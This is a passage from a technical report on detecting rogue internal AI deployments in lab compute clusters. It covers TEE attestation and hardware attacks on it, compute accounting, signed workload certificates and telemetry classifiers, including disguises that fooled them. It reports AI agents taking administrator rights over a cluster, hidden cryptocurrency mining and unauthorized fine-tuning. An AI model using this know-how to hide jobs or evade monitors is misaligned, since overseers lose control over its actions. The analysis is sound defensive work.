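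Controlling the key does not stop a hidden job that needs no protected weights, such as ROME's mining. To cover such jobs, a lab would have to require a valid report from every chip before giving it work. Even then, each report covers only one virtual machine, so the host could run a hidden job in another. Gloria Z estimates that diverting 1 percent of a 10,000-GPU data center would supply 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in a proposed treaty on AI development. A lab would need compute accounting to notice the missing capacity, perhaps with signed records of past work.

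### Whom the published designs trust

Both *Confidential Inference Systems* and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* address the case where a company wants to run its model on another company's cloud servers, for customers who don't want either company to read their data. The two designs have similar boundaries between trusted and untrusted parties.

| | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
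| Untrusted | Everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, storage and network; each company also distrusts the others | Anyone with privileged access to the platform, including cluster, host, storage, network and support staff |
| Trusted | The chip's signing key, the approved program and whoever can edit the rules for releasing keys | The model provider to define the approved program, the key-release authority to enforce the rules, and the platform operator to keep the service running |
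| Out of scope | Training and fine-tuning, backups of the weights, and links between AI chips | A malicious program from the model provider, flaws in the inference code, logging of prompts by the application, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels, physical attacks and denial of service |

A lab may fill most of these roles itself. It trains the model, writes the inference program, decides which version to approve and often runs the machines. An agent with the permissions of an engineer on the inference team would therefore be on the trusted side of both designs. NVIDIA explicitly excludes the case in which the model provider supplies a malicious program, but a lab has to worry about that case if agents help write its inference software.

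The designs offer more protection against an agent that gains control of a host. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights over a rented cloud cluster. Such rights would not normally let an agent read weights inside a correctly configured trusted execution environment (TEE), but they might let it delete jobs or start new ones.

NVIDIA's exclusion of denial of service matters less to a lab than to a cloud customer. The platform operator can still delete a protected job, block its network connection or refuse to schedule it, so a lab that suspects misuse can stop the job without reading its memory. Finding out what the job did is harder, because the TEE protection that guards approved jobs against theft would also hide an unapproved job from investigators. *AI Security Priorities* lists barriers to TEE adoption, including uncertainty about how to respond to incidents without inspecting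 the contents.

In *Confidential Inference Systems*, Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly consider a lab that wants protection from its own staff. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, they suggest that the owner might keep the weights encrypted from the start of training, so that even the owner has no direct access. They take their guidance for such models from a report by RAND, a policy research organization, which recommends generating the key inside the TEE and auditing and signing the TEE's code in advance. An agent with an employee's permissions would then never handle a readable copy of the weights. But the weights would have to stay in a TEE throughout training, and the paper does not cover how to design such a system.

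### Who controls the approved list

The key management service only compares values against a list, so its decisions are only as reliable as that list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the release rules can, in effect, decrypt the weights. That includes anyone who takes over an account with those rights.

They consider three places to put the service. A cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but someone who compromises the lab's cloud account could change the rules. A server that the lab runs itself avoids that risk, but the lab must secure its connections and write the code that checks reports. The lab can also run the service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's top two security levels effectively require this third option, though it is difficult to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. For especially risky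 models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when an approved program needs the key.

The lab also has to remove a program's measurement from the list when someone finds a security flaw in that program. The flawed version will still produce a genuine report, so if its measurement is still on the list, an attacker could run that version and receive the key.

Even an up-to-date list of approved programs does not show that each program matches the source code staff reviewed. The machine that turns source code into a runnable program could be compromised and insert extra code. One defense is a reproducible build, in which separate teams build the program from the same source and check that the results are identical. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not yet standard practice.

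#### If agents write the listed software

These precautions depend on people being able to understand and review the software on the list. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* discusses whether that will remain true once agents do most of a lab's research. The post describes a scenario with 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding model, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, roughly equivalent to six million human programmers.

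In the more optimistic case, these agents use the cluster much as machine-learning researchers do. They submit jobs to a scheduler that limits their permissions, and people maintain the scheduler and the layers beneath it. In the more pessimistic case, the agents rewrite the routers, scheduler, operating-system kernel and drivers that connect GPUs.

A lab might let AI agents write security-critical code for several reasons. New networking equipment often needs new code, some of it security-critical. Faster infrastructure would make better use of scarce chips. A lab might also want to replace commercial software quickly because it fears that attackers know the software's flaws, or because it is rebuilding a data center for better physical security. However, Redwood Research guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from code that isn't security-critical, such as new model architectures,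 and it considers the outcome quite uncertain.

The value of attestation depends on which parts of the software agents write. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. Agents could therefore rewrite the scheduler and routers without being able to read protected weights, provided the hardware works as intended. But the kernel and GPU drivers inside the TEE run next to the decrypted weights. If agents write those and the lab approves them, a valid report shows only that the machine is running the agents' code unmodified.

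A TEE reduces the amount of software that people must review, but a substantial amount remains. Gloria Z recommends removing everything from the protected virtual machine except the kernel, the program that starts other programs, and the application. The kernel has to stay because the GPU driver needs it. People would also have to control the build machines and the list. If agents handle all of these, the lab again depends on how well it can supervise the agents, which is the problem attestation was supposed to make easier.

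Keeping agents away from infrastructure isn't a complete solution either. Redwood Research points out that even in the optimistic case, agents with legitimate access to a dangerous model's weights might start a rogue internal deployment without breaking any security rule.

### Attacks on the hardware

Everything so far assumes that secrets inside the TEE stay confidential and that only genuine chips can sign reports. Researchers have broken both assumptions on some hardware, and the attacks differ in the access they require.

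Some attacks need only software. One kind uses a side channel, an indirect source of information, such as the timing of a computation, that lets one program infer what another is doing. Gloria Z cites Spectre and Foreshadow, two attacks that exploited processors' performance features to expose protected memory to other software on the same machine. Vendors can patch many such flaws, but some fixes slow the processor. Side channels matter inside a lab because agents routinely run code on shared machines.

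Other software attacks require control of the host. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found that someone with full control of the host, including its firmware, could forge valid attestation reports on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, without physical access to the machine. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on TEE-based digital credentials, cites earlier attacks that forged reports on AMD's system or let a malicious host read and change protected memory on Intel's.

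An agent that submits jobs as an ordinary user normally lacks this much control. Administrator rights over a rented cloud cluster usually don't extend to the provider's firmware. An agent that maintains a lab's own servers might have more access. That possibility weakens the argument that agents can safely write everything outside the TEE, because these attacks start from control of the host.

The most damaging attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, require physical access. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the attacker in both must install a device between the server's main memory and its socket. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's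 attestation checks while running programs without any TEE protection.

Software updates are unlikely to fix this. Intel told the researchers that an update could not correct the memory encryption on current processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic as of 2026.

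An agent can't install such a device itself, but these attacks still matter if a person helps it. A key taken from one machine can also sign false reports about software running elsewhere, so a lab shouldn't accept a report just because it came from a genuine Intel chip. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter rule of accepting reports only from specific processors in secure locations, and several operators are now implementing it. This rule suits a lab because it can keep a list of the processors it owns.

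### Cost and support across clusters

Confidential computing now slows inference only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with and without it on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Their result is similar to the figure in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, 98 percent of unprotected performance. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology.

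| Workload on B200 GPUs | Performance cost |
|---|---|
| Inference, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Inference, standard software without changes | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | About 10–13% |

The GPUs compute just as fast inside the TEE. The slowdown comes from encrypting commands and data that move between chips, so training slows down more because its GPUs constantly exchange data. One training run in a faster, lower-precision number format took 24 percent longer with protection on. If a 10 percent slowdown held for a 10,000-GPU training run, the lab would lose the equivalent of about 1,000 GPUs. But Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and they did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection resists attack.

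Scale is a bigger obstacle than speed. NVIDIA's earlier protected mode for multiple GPUs required a single system with eight H100 or H200 chips. On the newer B200 system, Asad and Grunseid report that turning on protection blocks the direct network path between GPUs in different servers. Data must instead pass through each server's main processor, which would seriously hamper large training runs. An emerging standard would allow direct connections within the protected area, but their system did not yet have the hardware and drivers for it.

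NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack of its next-generation system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it lists as in full production. Each rack contains 36 main processors and 72 GPUs, nine times as many GPUs as the earlier systems. A 10,000-GPU cluster would still need 139 racks, and a training run across them would also depend on the links between racks.

Adoption has concentrated on inference for similar reasons. *AI Security Priorities* identifies two partnerships on confidential inference, Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, and notes that training has received less attention. It ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among its proposed areas of work, but describes a large gap between demonstrations and production systems. There is also no common standard for checking reports from different manufacturers' TEEs, so a lab with several kinds of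 chips must build more of the verification itself.

Labs would also lose some visibility into their chips. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's protected mode disables detailed GPU profiling and fine-grained timing because both could leak secrets. A lab could still read power draw and overall utilization, but it would have less data for inferring what a protected job is doing.

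## How compute accounting looks for missing chip-hours

A lab that relied only on attestation could miss a chip that ran without producing a report. Compute accounting could reveal that chip's work because its hours would be missing from the lab's records.

The most detailed versions of this method are in two treaty proposals, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The basic steps are:

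1. Register every chip in the data center.
2. Record every job, including the chips it used, when it started and ended, and enough detail for someone to repeat it.
3. Check a sample of those records against independent evidence.
4. Add up the hours that nobody can explain, and show that they are too few for a violation.

The result is a balance:

unexplained hours = capacity − verified jobs − verified idle time

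A job that appears in the records but fails its check stays in the unexplained total. Idle time needs evidence too, because a chip the scheduler lists as free might be busy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests putting electricity meters on the units that power each server. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a related check on one H200, comparing the current the chip drew with its declared work. That check depends on a complete and honestly recorded baseline.

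### How small a job the balance can reveal

A cluster of 10,000 chips, for example, has a capacity of 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month (720 hours). If the lab verifies jobs that used 6.6 million chip-hours and confirms that chips sat idle for another 528,000, then 72,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That is 1 percent of capacity, or the equivalent of 100 chips running all month.

| Use of the cluster | Chip-hours | Share of the month's capacity |
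|---|---|---|
| Training run at the EU's systemic-risk threshold | About 7 million | Nearly all |
| Unexplained hours in this example | 72,000 | 1% |
| One model copy on 16 chips, all month | 11,520 | 0.16% |
| Ten chips for one hour | 10 | 0.00014% |

At 72,000 chip-hours a month, a hidden training run would need about eight years to reach the EU threshold, so a treaty inspector could reasonably accept a discrepancy of that size. A lab worried about rogue deployments could not accept it, because six copies of a model that needs 16 chips could run all month within the same 1 percent. Accounting is far better suited to detecting large training runs than a rogue deployment of one or a few model copies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its scope to uses of thousands of chips for several months.

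The 1 percent is an assumption, and getting well below it would be difficult for an inspector who has to work out how many hours a job should have taken. Chips differ widely in utilization, the share of their maximum speed that they achieve. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the code. One proposed solution is to assume that every declared job ran efficiently:

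hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

Suppose a team trains a model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations on H100s, which can each perform about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour at peak. If the inspector assumes 40 percent utilization, the formula gives about 69,000 chip-hours. If the team's code reached only 30 percent, the job took about 93,000. The inspector would be left with roughly 23,000 unexplained chip-hours even though nobody had done anything wrong, enough to run two 16-chip copies of a model all month.

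An inspector could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw. But training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips can perform more operations than the developer declares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The weather also affects throughput, which varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 model. That is several times the 0.16 percent that one model copy would use in the example. The remaining option is to check whether each chip's readings match the pattern expected of its declared job, which is a form of workload classification.

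A lab can avoid much of this estimation because its scheduler records chip-hours directly, but the lab still has to check that a job did the work described in its record.

For some violations, an inspector can rule out chip-hours without knowing what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The chips could then serve a model to users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run, so an inspector looking for such a run could exclude all their hours. This would do little against a rogue deployment, because a model copy that needs 16 chips fits inside one group.

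### Checking whether the records are true

Nobody has to check every record to learn whether false ones are common. If a share *p* of the records is false and an auditor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device, not yet built, that would keep fingerprints of all traffic entering or leaving a data center. The paper calculates that if 0.1 percent of records were false, 3,200 checks would detect the false reporting with 96 percent confidence, no matter how many records there are.

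A single false record is much harder to find. If the average job on the 10,000-chip cluster used 64 chips for 12 hours, a fully occupied month would contain about 9,400 jobs. Checking 3,200 of them would catch a single false record only about 34 percent of the time. This assumes that the auditor can always recognize a false record, which the methods below are meant to make possible.

#### Re-running declared jobs

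The most direct check is to repeat part of the job. Training programs periodically save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. An auditor picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one, runs the recorded code on the recorded data and compares the result with the later one. For inference, the auditor re-runs a sample of prompts. Repeating 1 percent of a training run takes roughly 1 percent of the original computing.

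*Verifying International Agreements on AI* requires the auditor to establish both that re-running the declared job produces the recorded results and that producing such a record without having done the job is impractical. A match on a few segments supports only the first. The second requires further constraints, such as random starting weights and a random order of training data that the auditor can verify. A random order is not possible when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. The paper also acknowledges that these constraints have had only limited testing.

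Even when a record is accurate, a re-run may not match it exactly, because chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. According to the proposal, controlling this variation adds little overhead for inference. In some training experiments, the variation was small compared with the differences caused by a false record.

Researchers have built systems that do parts of this. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the weights, and allows for normal numerical variation. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) saves intermediate results at the boundaries between blocks of a model's layers. A customer can then choose a block and a range of training steps for a trusted execution environment to recompute. Both systems are designed for customers who pay another company to train a model. A cryptographic proof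 that the whole job ran correctly would be a stronger guarantee, but according to *OVIG*, such proofs still take a lot of computation and are hard to scale to large models.

A lab can re-run jobs on its own chips, without the neutral data center that a treaty would need. The job's owner must have kept the code, data, settings and random seed. Short experiments may not have saved checkpoints, so the lab would have to repeat them from the beginning.

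#### Signed workload certificates

A certificate is a record of a job, signed by the machine while the job is running so that nobody can change the record later without being detected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a design in which protected system software receives each job's declaration and either checks it against the code or the data, or signs a log for someone to check later. Certificates rely on the same signing keys as attestation, but they describe a particular job as well as the software on the machine.

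An auditor also has to notice if someone withholds a certificate. Under the proposal, each chip could count the certificates it issues, so a missing one would leave a gap in the count. Each certificate could also state the chip-hours it covers, so the operator would have to produce all of them to explain the cluster's total use. A stricter version would limit what a chip can do unless it receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

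Parts of this exist. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working proof of concept in which engineers submit training jobs through a controlled interface and receive a signed list of the data, settings and resulting model. It handles only classification and regression on tables and images, which are far smaller tasks than training a frontier model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing signed training records in April 2025.

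Petrie and Aarne point out that signed records of this kind are harder to falsify but don't stop anyone from running other software that produces no record. A lab that uses certificates therefore also needs to balance its chip-hours, because a job without a certificate will show up only as missing capacity.

#### Devices beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would move the checking to a separate device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the chip and everything else. It could inspect the data and instructions passing through, sign statements about them and, if its owner wished, block jobs that broke a rule. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would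 erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

The guarantee processor could log each operation sent to the chip and recompute a random sample of the results. It could also fingerprint the chip's memory at random moments so that an auditor could compare the fingerprints with the job's record. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an operation log would produce 10 kilobytes per second per chip. At that rate, a 10,000-chip cluster would generate about 260 terabytes a month, which is manageable for a large data center.

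Inside a lab, the separate processor would matter more than the enclosure, because an agent that fully controlled the host would not automatically control the log.

The complete device is still a proposal. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described a prototype that measures a chip's power use. They estimated that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work. One to four of those years would go to adding the feature to leading designs, and the rest to waiting for older chips to fall out of use. Adding a device to existing servers would be faster, for example by replacing the network card, which already handles the data a server exchanges with the rest of the cluster.

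*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives rough estimates, from November 2024, of how long verification mechanisms would take to develop. The estimates are for cases where the suspect is a well-resourced government, so simpler versions for a lab might take less time.

| Method | What exists | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of jobs | Scheduler and billing records; no standard registry detailed enough for re-running jobs | Under 1 year |
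| Re-running declared jobs | Research systems such as *OVIG* | 1–5 years |
| Signed workload certificates | *AIBoMGen*, for small training tasks | None given |
| FlexHEGs | A power-measurement prototype | 2–5 years |

### Work split into smaller jobs

When a rule applies only above a certain size, people have a reason to divide their work, just as some bank customers break up a large payment to avoid a reporting requirement. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines whether cloud providers could detect a customer who splits or disguises a large training run to stay under a legal threshold.

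Their argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training.
- Each provider can record the hardware a job reserves, how long it runs, its energy use and its network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- The customer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that took three years or more would be out of date.

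The method first labels each job as training, potentially training or not training, based on its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. A job counts as potentially training if it exceeds the limit for any of these three measures. Because several jobs may belong to one training run, the limit on operations for a single job is much lower than the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest 10<sup>24</sup> operations if the law requires reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. The provider then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data. If the total is too large or the work too fast, someone inspects the customer.

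Seferis and Fist conclude that this method would detect every kind of splitting they consider, except training divided into parts that exchange almost no data. They base this on analysis and did not test the method on real jobs. They note that public datasets of cloud workloads are not representative of frontier training. They argue that frequent false alarms are acceptable because few companies can afford such training, and inspecting those companies is a small burden compared with the harm of missing a dangerous run.

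A lab already meets the assumptions about access, but the assumption about the customer's goal doesn't hold for an agent trying to finish an assigned task or run one extra model copy. Performing 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed, roughly 60 times what a 16-chip model copy uses in a month. If limits were low enough to flag that copy, the lab would also have to inspect much of its ordinary research.

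Adding up related jobs is still useful at a smaller scale, because fifty short jobs from one account may each look trivial but together use a noticeable share of the cluster.

### What changes inside one lab

The published procedure closest to what a lab could do now comes from export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit of how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer. The company collects its allocation logs and billing records and calculates each job's operations from the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilization and the time they were active. It then adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours billed. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium and note that export authorities do not yet use it.

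A lab could do the same for employees, projects and agents. Its scheduler already records which account reserved which chips, and if the lab rents the cluster, the cloud company's bill provides a separate count. A lab that owns its chips could use power meters instead. The second count matters because a job missing from the scheduler's log would also be missing from any total calculated from that log.

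Avellar and Grunewald suggest reporting twice a year, which is far too slow for catching an agent. Shorter accounting periods also make short jobs easier to find, provided the records are accurate over those periods. Ten chips working for an hour use a negligible share of a 10,000-chip cluster's monthly capacity, but 0.1 percent of its capacity for that hour. Shorter periods don't make a continuously running 16-chip model copy easier to find, because it uses 0.16 percent of the cluster's capacity whether the lab checks hourly or monthly.

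Poor research records are likely to be a bigger problem. A production service may run the same program for weeks, but researchers try many small variations, and some of their jobs crash and restart. Someone who submits 20 experiments before going home has little reason to describe each one carefully, and may reuse yesterday's label. If 2 percent of the 9,400 jobs in the earlier illustration had careless labels, the lab would have nearly 190 discrepancies to resolve every month. A hidden job would add one more, and staff who had found only careless labels so far might not look at it closely.

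Better records would still not show whether anyone wanted the work done. Suppose an agent is allowed to use an employee's quota of 64 GPUs and starts a 12-hour fine-tuning run that nobody requested. It describes the run accurately. The scheduler records 768 chip-hours, the power readings are consistent with that, and a re-run reproduces the result. Every chip-hour is accounted for, even though the job is unauthorized. To notice this, the lab would have to match each job to an approval that the agent could not have written itself.

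More sophisticated hardware would not settle the question either. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a flexHEG cannot determine how someone will use the result of a computation. They give the example of a search for security flaws, where the device cannot detect whether the user intends to fix the flaws or exploit them.

Misuse of an approved inference service is even harder to detect through compute accounting. If the lab assigns 16 chips to a service for 30 days, its accounts already include those 11,520 chip-hours. An agent that sends prompts to the service for its own project doesn't start a new job or occupy another chip. The lab would have to look for that use in the service's request logs, which are ordinary software records.

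## Experiments on recognizing workloads from chip readings

Compute accounting doesn't show what a chip computed during an approved hour. Workload classification tries to infer this from the chip's telemetry. Most researchers who have tested it had in mind treaties or regulations that would restrict the training of large models, so they mainly tested whether they could tell that a chip was training one. Researchers can now do this well under test conditions, but a lab investigating a rogue deployment would need to answer a different question.

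### How training shows up in routine readings

In each cycle of training, the model processes a batch of data (the forward pass), then the program works backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass) and updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of data.

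In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether such differences show up in nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide. Once a second, they recorded how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory the job occupied, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic into and out of the chip. Taking these readings does not measurably slow the job, and none of them exposes the model's weights, data or code.

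The experiments consisted of 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours. The paper lists 162 distinct workloads in its text but 149 in its table. The figures below come from the table.

| Kind of work | Workloads | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 93 | 867 |
| Inference | 40 | 352 |
| Other, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining | 16 | 185 |

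In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise the training as something else.

For the main results, they cut each run into 30-second windows. Each window contains 30 readings of each of the nine values, or 270 numbers, which they turned into 166 statistics, such as average power draw, how much it varied and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest of 400 decision trees then labeled each window. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to the statistics, and the trees then vote on the label.

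The version meant for deployment first separates machine learning from other workloads, then separates training from inference. The second stage uses patterns over time, not absolute levels of power and memory use, so it can't memorize how much power a particular chip or model draws.

Those patterns matter because a snapshot is often ambiguous. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, or 35 percent, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training.

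### Accuracy on ordinary and disguised training

The classifier did very well overall, but its accuracy dropped sharply on a few kinds of disguised training.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows labeled correctly, across all runs | 98.2% |
| Training windows recognized as training (recall) | 98.9% |
| Other windows mislabeled as training (false-positive rate) | 3.06% |
| Training under unfamiliar disguises, average of 18 families | 95.2% |
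| Training on several GPUs under unfamiliar disguises | At least 99.6% |
| Training under unfamiliar disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

The lower half of the table comes from five rounds of testing. In each round, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on examples of them. The rounds produced 20 families of disguises. The retrained classifier recognized every family it had examples of, but a lab can't count on having examples of everything an agent might try. So Rahman and Tajdari also left one family at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family.

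The average was 95.2 percent and most families scored close to 100 percent, but one scored only 59 percent even though it was designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. Training on several GPUs was easier to recognize because the data exchanged between chips gave the classifier more information. This helps a treaty inspector, but a small hidden job in a lab might use only one chip.

These figures may be too pessimistic for the agents that METR observed, which mostly overreached to finish a task. An agent that fine-tunes a model without permission, but doesn't try to disguise the training, would produce ordinary training readings. The classifier averaged 97.6 percent accuracy on ordinary workloads of a kind missing from its examples. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the examples, accuracy on that GPU was 100 percent in eight of nine cases and above 99 percent in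 the ninth.

The lowest scores matter more inside a lab than under a treaty. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario for governance, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. A lab might create the same situation by accident if it kept the classifier in a code repository that its agents could read.

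Their tests also left out much of what a large lab runs. The tests used no more than eight GPUs in a single machine, and the models trained had up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The tests did not include inference services with many simultaneous users, which probably account for much of the legitimate work on a frontier lab's chips.

### False alarms at cluster scale

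A lab trains models all the time, so an alarm for every training job would be useless. The classifier can help only when it contradicts the records, for example by labeling a job as training when the scheduler lists it as inference. Consider a lab that runs 10,000 legitimate non-training jobs in a day, along with one hidden training job that its records describe as something else. If the classifier gives one verdict per job, with the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the expected numbers are:

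false alarms = 10,000 × 0.0306 = 306

true alarms = 1 × 0.989 ≈ 1

At most one alarm in 307 would be real. At five minutes each, checking a single day's alarms would take staff more than 25 hours. In the experiments, 97.4 percent of the windows that the same classifier labeled as training really were training. The results differ because training made up 62 percent of the experimental runs but only one in 10,001 of the lab's jobs in this example. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be roughly 300 times lower, at about 0.01 percent.

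The number of false alarms depends heavily on the number of jobs. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier accounting example ran about 310 jobs a day. Even if none of them were training, the same error rate would produce only about ten false alarms a day, which a small team could check. A lab with many short jobs would have far more to check.

Counting one verdict per job is also a simplification, because the 3.06 percent applies to 30-second windows. A 12-hour job contains 1,440 windows, and at that rate about 44 would get the wrong label. A lab would therefore have to combine results from many windows before raising an alarm. It could also require a higher score before labeling a window as training, as Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud companies to do, but it would then miss more real training.

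Combining windows works well against random errors but does little when a legitimate program resembles training throughout its run. There is some evidence that this happens. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current in five-second traces. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on language models it had not seen before. They also trained a second version on examples of disguised training to make it harder to fool.

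Kimpson later applied both versions to new recordings of an H200. The second version labeled every window of prefill as training. Prefill is the ordinary stage of inference in which a model reads a prompt before it starts to reply. The original version mislabeled only 2.4 percent of those windows, but it completely missed one run of hidden training that the second version caught. The two studies used somewhat different recording equipment, which may explain part of the result. Still, a lab that retrains its classifier to catch more disguises should check whether the classifier has started to flag normal inference.

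### Approved and unapproved work look alike

Even a classifier that never made a mistake would miss the threat that Greenblatt ranks first, a rogue deployment. It would correctly label the rogue deployment "inference", the same label it gives the lab's normal business. The classifier separates training from other work but does not identify who approved either.

| Unauthorized use | Correct label | Does the label contradict the lab's records? |
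|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning recorded as inference | Training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning recorded accurately but approved by nobody | Training | No |
| Cryptocurrency mining on chips assigned to training | Neither | Yes |
| Rogue deployment recorded as inference | Inference | No |
| Unapproved prompts to an approved inference service | Inference | No |

The mining row matches the ROME case, where the chips belonged to training servers. Rahman and Tajdari's data included 36 mining runs, but their main figures measure how well the classifier recognizes training, not mining.

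A lab would need more detailed readings to distinguish one inference job from another. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses counters that record what happens inside each small program a GPU runs. Rahman and Tajdari, who also compare the two methods, report that Wave distinguished families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. Wave's overhead is 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a job that normally takes one minute would take between 13 and 54 minutes. The counters come from a tool for finding performance problems in code, and its makers did not intend it to run continuously.

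Wave is mainly meant to check a model's size. How much arithmetic and memory traffic a model needs depends on the number and width of its layers, so the counters can reveal whether it is larger or smaller than its operator declared. According to the project's code repository (sept-usc's *Wave*), the tests used claimed limits 25 percent above or below the true size. The tests of minimum size needed only two generated tokens (word fragments) per run, which suggests that a lab could run occasional spot checks instead of slowing down all its work.

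A spot check of this kind might reveal that a service declared as running a small model was running a frontier model. It would not catch a rogue deployment that used the same model as an approved service. It might also conflict with attestation, since Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's protected mode disables detailed profiling.

Kimpson's own method comes closer to what a lab needs, because it checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of permitted activity on one H200 (reading prompts, writing replies and sitting idle), with no examples of training. The check flags readings that differ enough from those recordings. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. Its alarm was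 also on for 99.8 percent of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, which a classifier that detects only training did not flag.

The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for every chip in a 10,000-GPU cluster, the lab would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, and less than half an hour of the test was inference, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

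These tests don't show whether the check would catch a rogue deployment, because none of the undeclared work was inference. Kimpson's baseline, the set of recordings that defines normal activity, included both inference and idleness, so a model running on a supposedly idle chip would probably have raised no alarm. A narrower baseline might have caught it. When Kimpson fitted the check only to recordings of a model writing replies, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so the two states are easy to tell apart.

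Keeping such baselines up to date would take a lot of work. A monitor using a short baseline recorded on one day flagged 29 percent of the same inference work on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends recording over several sessions, with a witness to confirm that nothing undeclared is running. Kimpson also recommends regularly testing the monitor on work it ought to flag, because a faulty monitor that raises no alerts can appear to be working. Kimpson used a single small model. A research cluster whose code changes many times a day would need far more recordings, and how much more work that would take is unknown.

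### Who could change the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the assumption that nobody can disable the readings, alter them or substitute others. They list three protections that would be needed to guarantee this when the chips' owner is the suspect:

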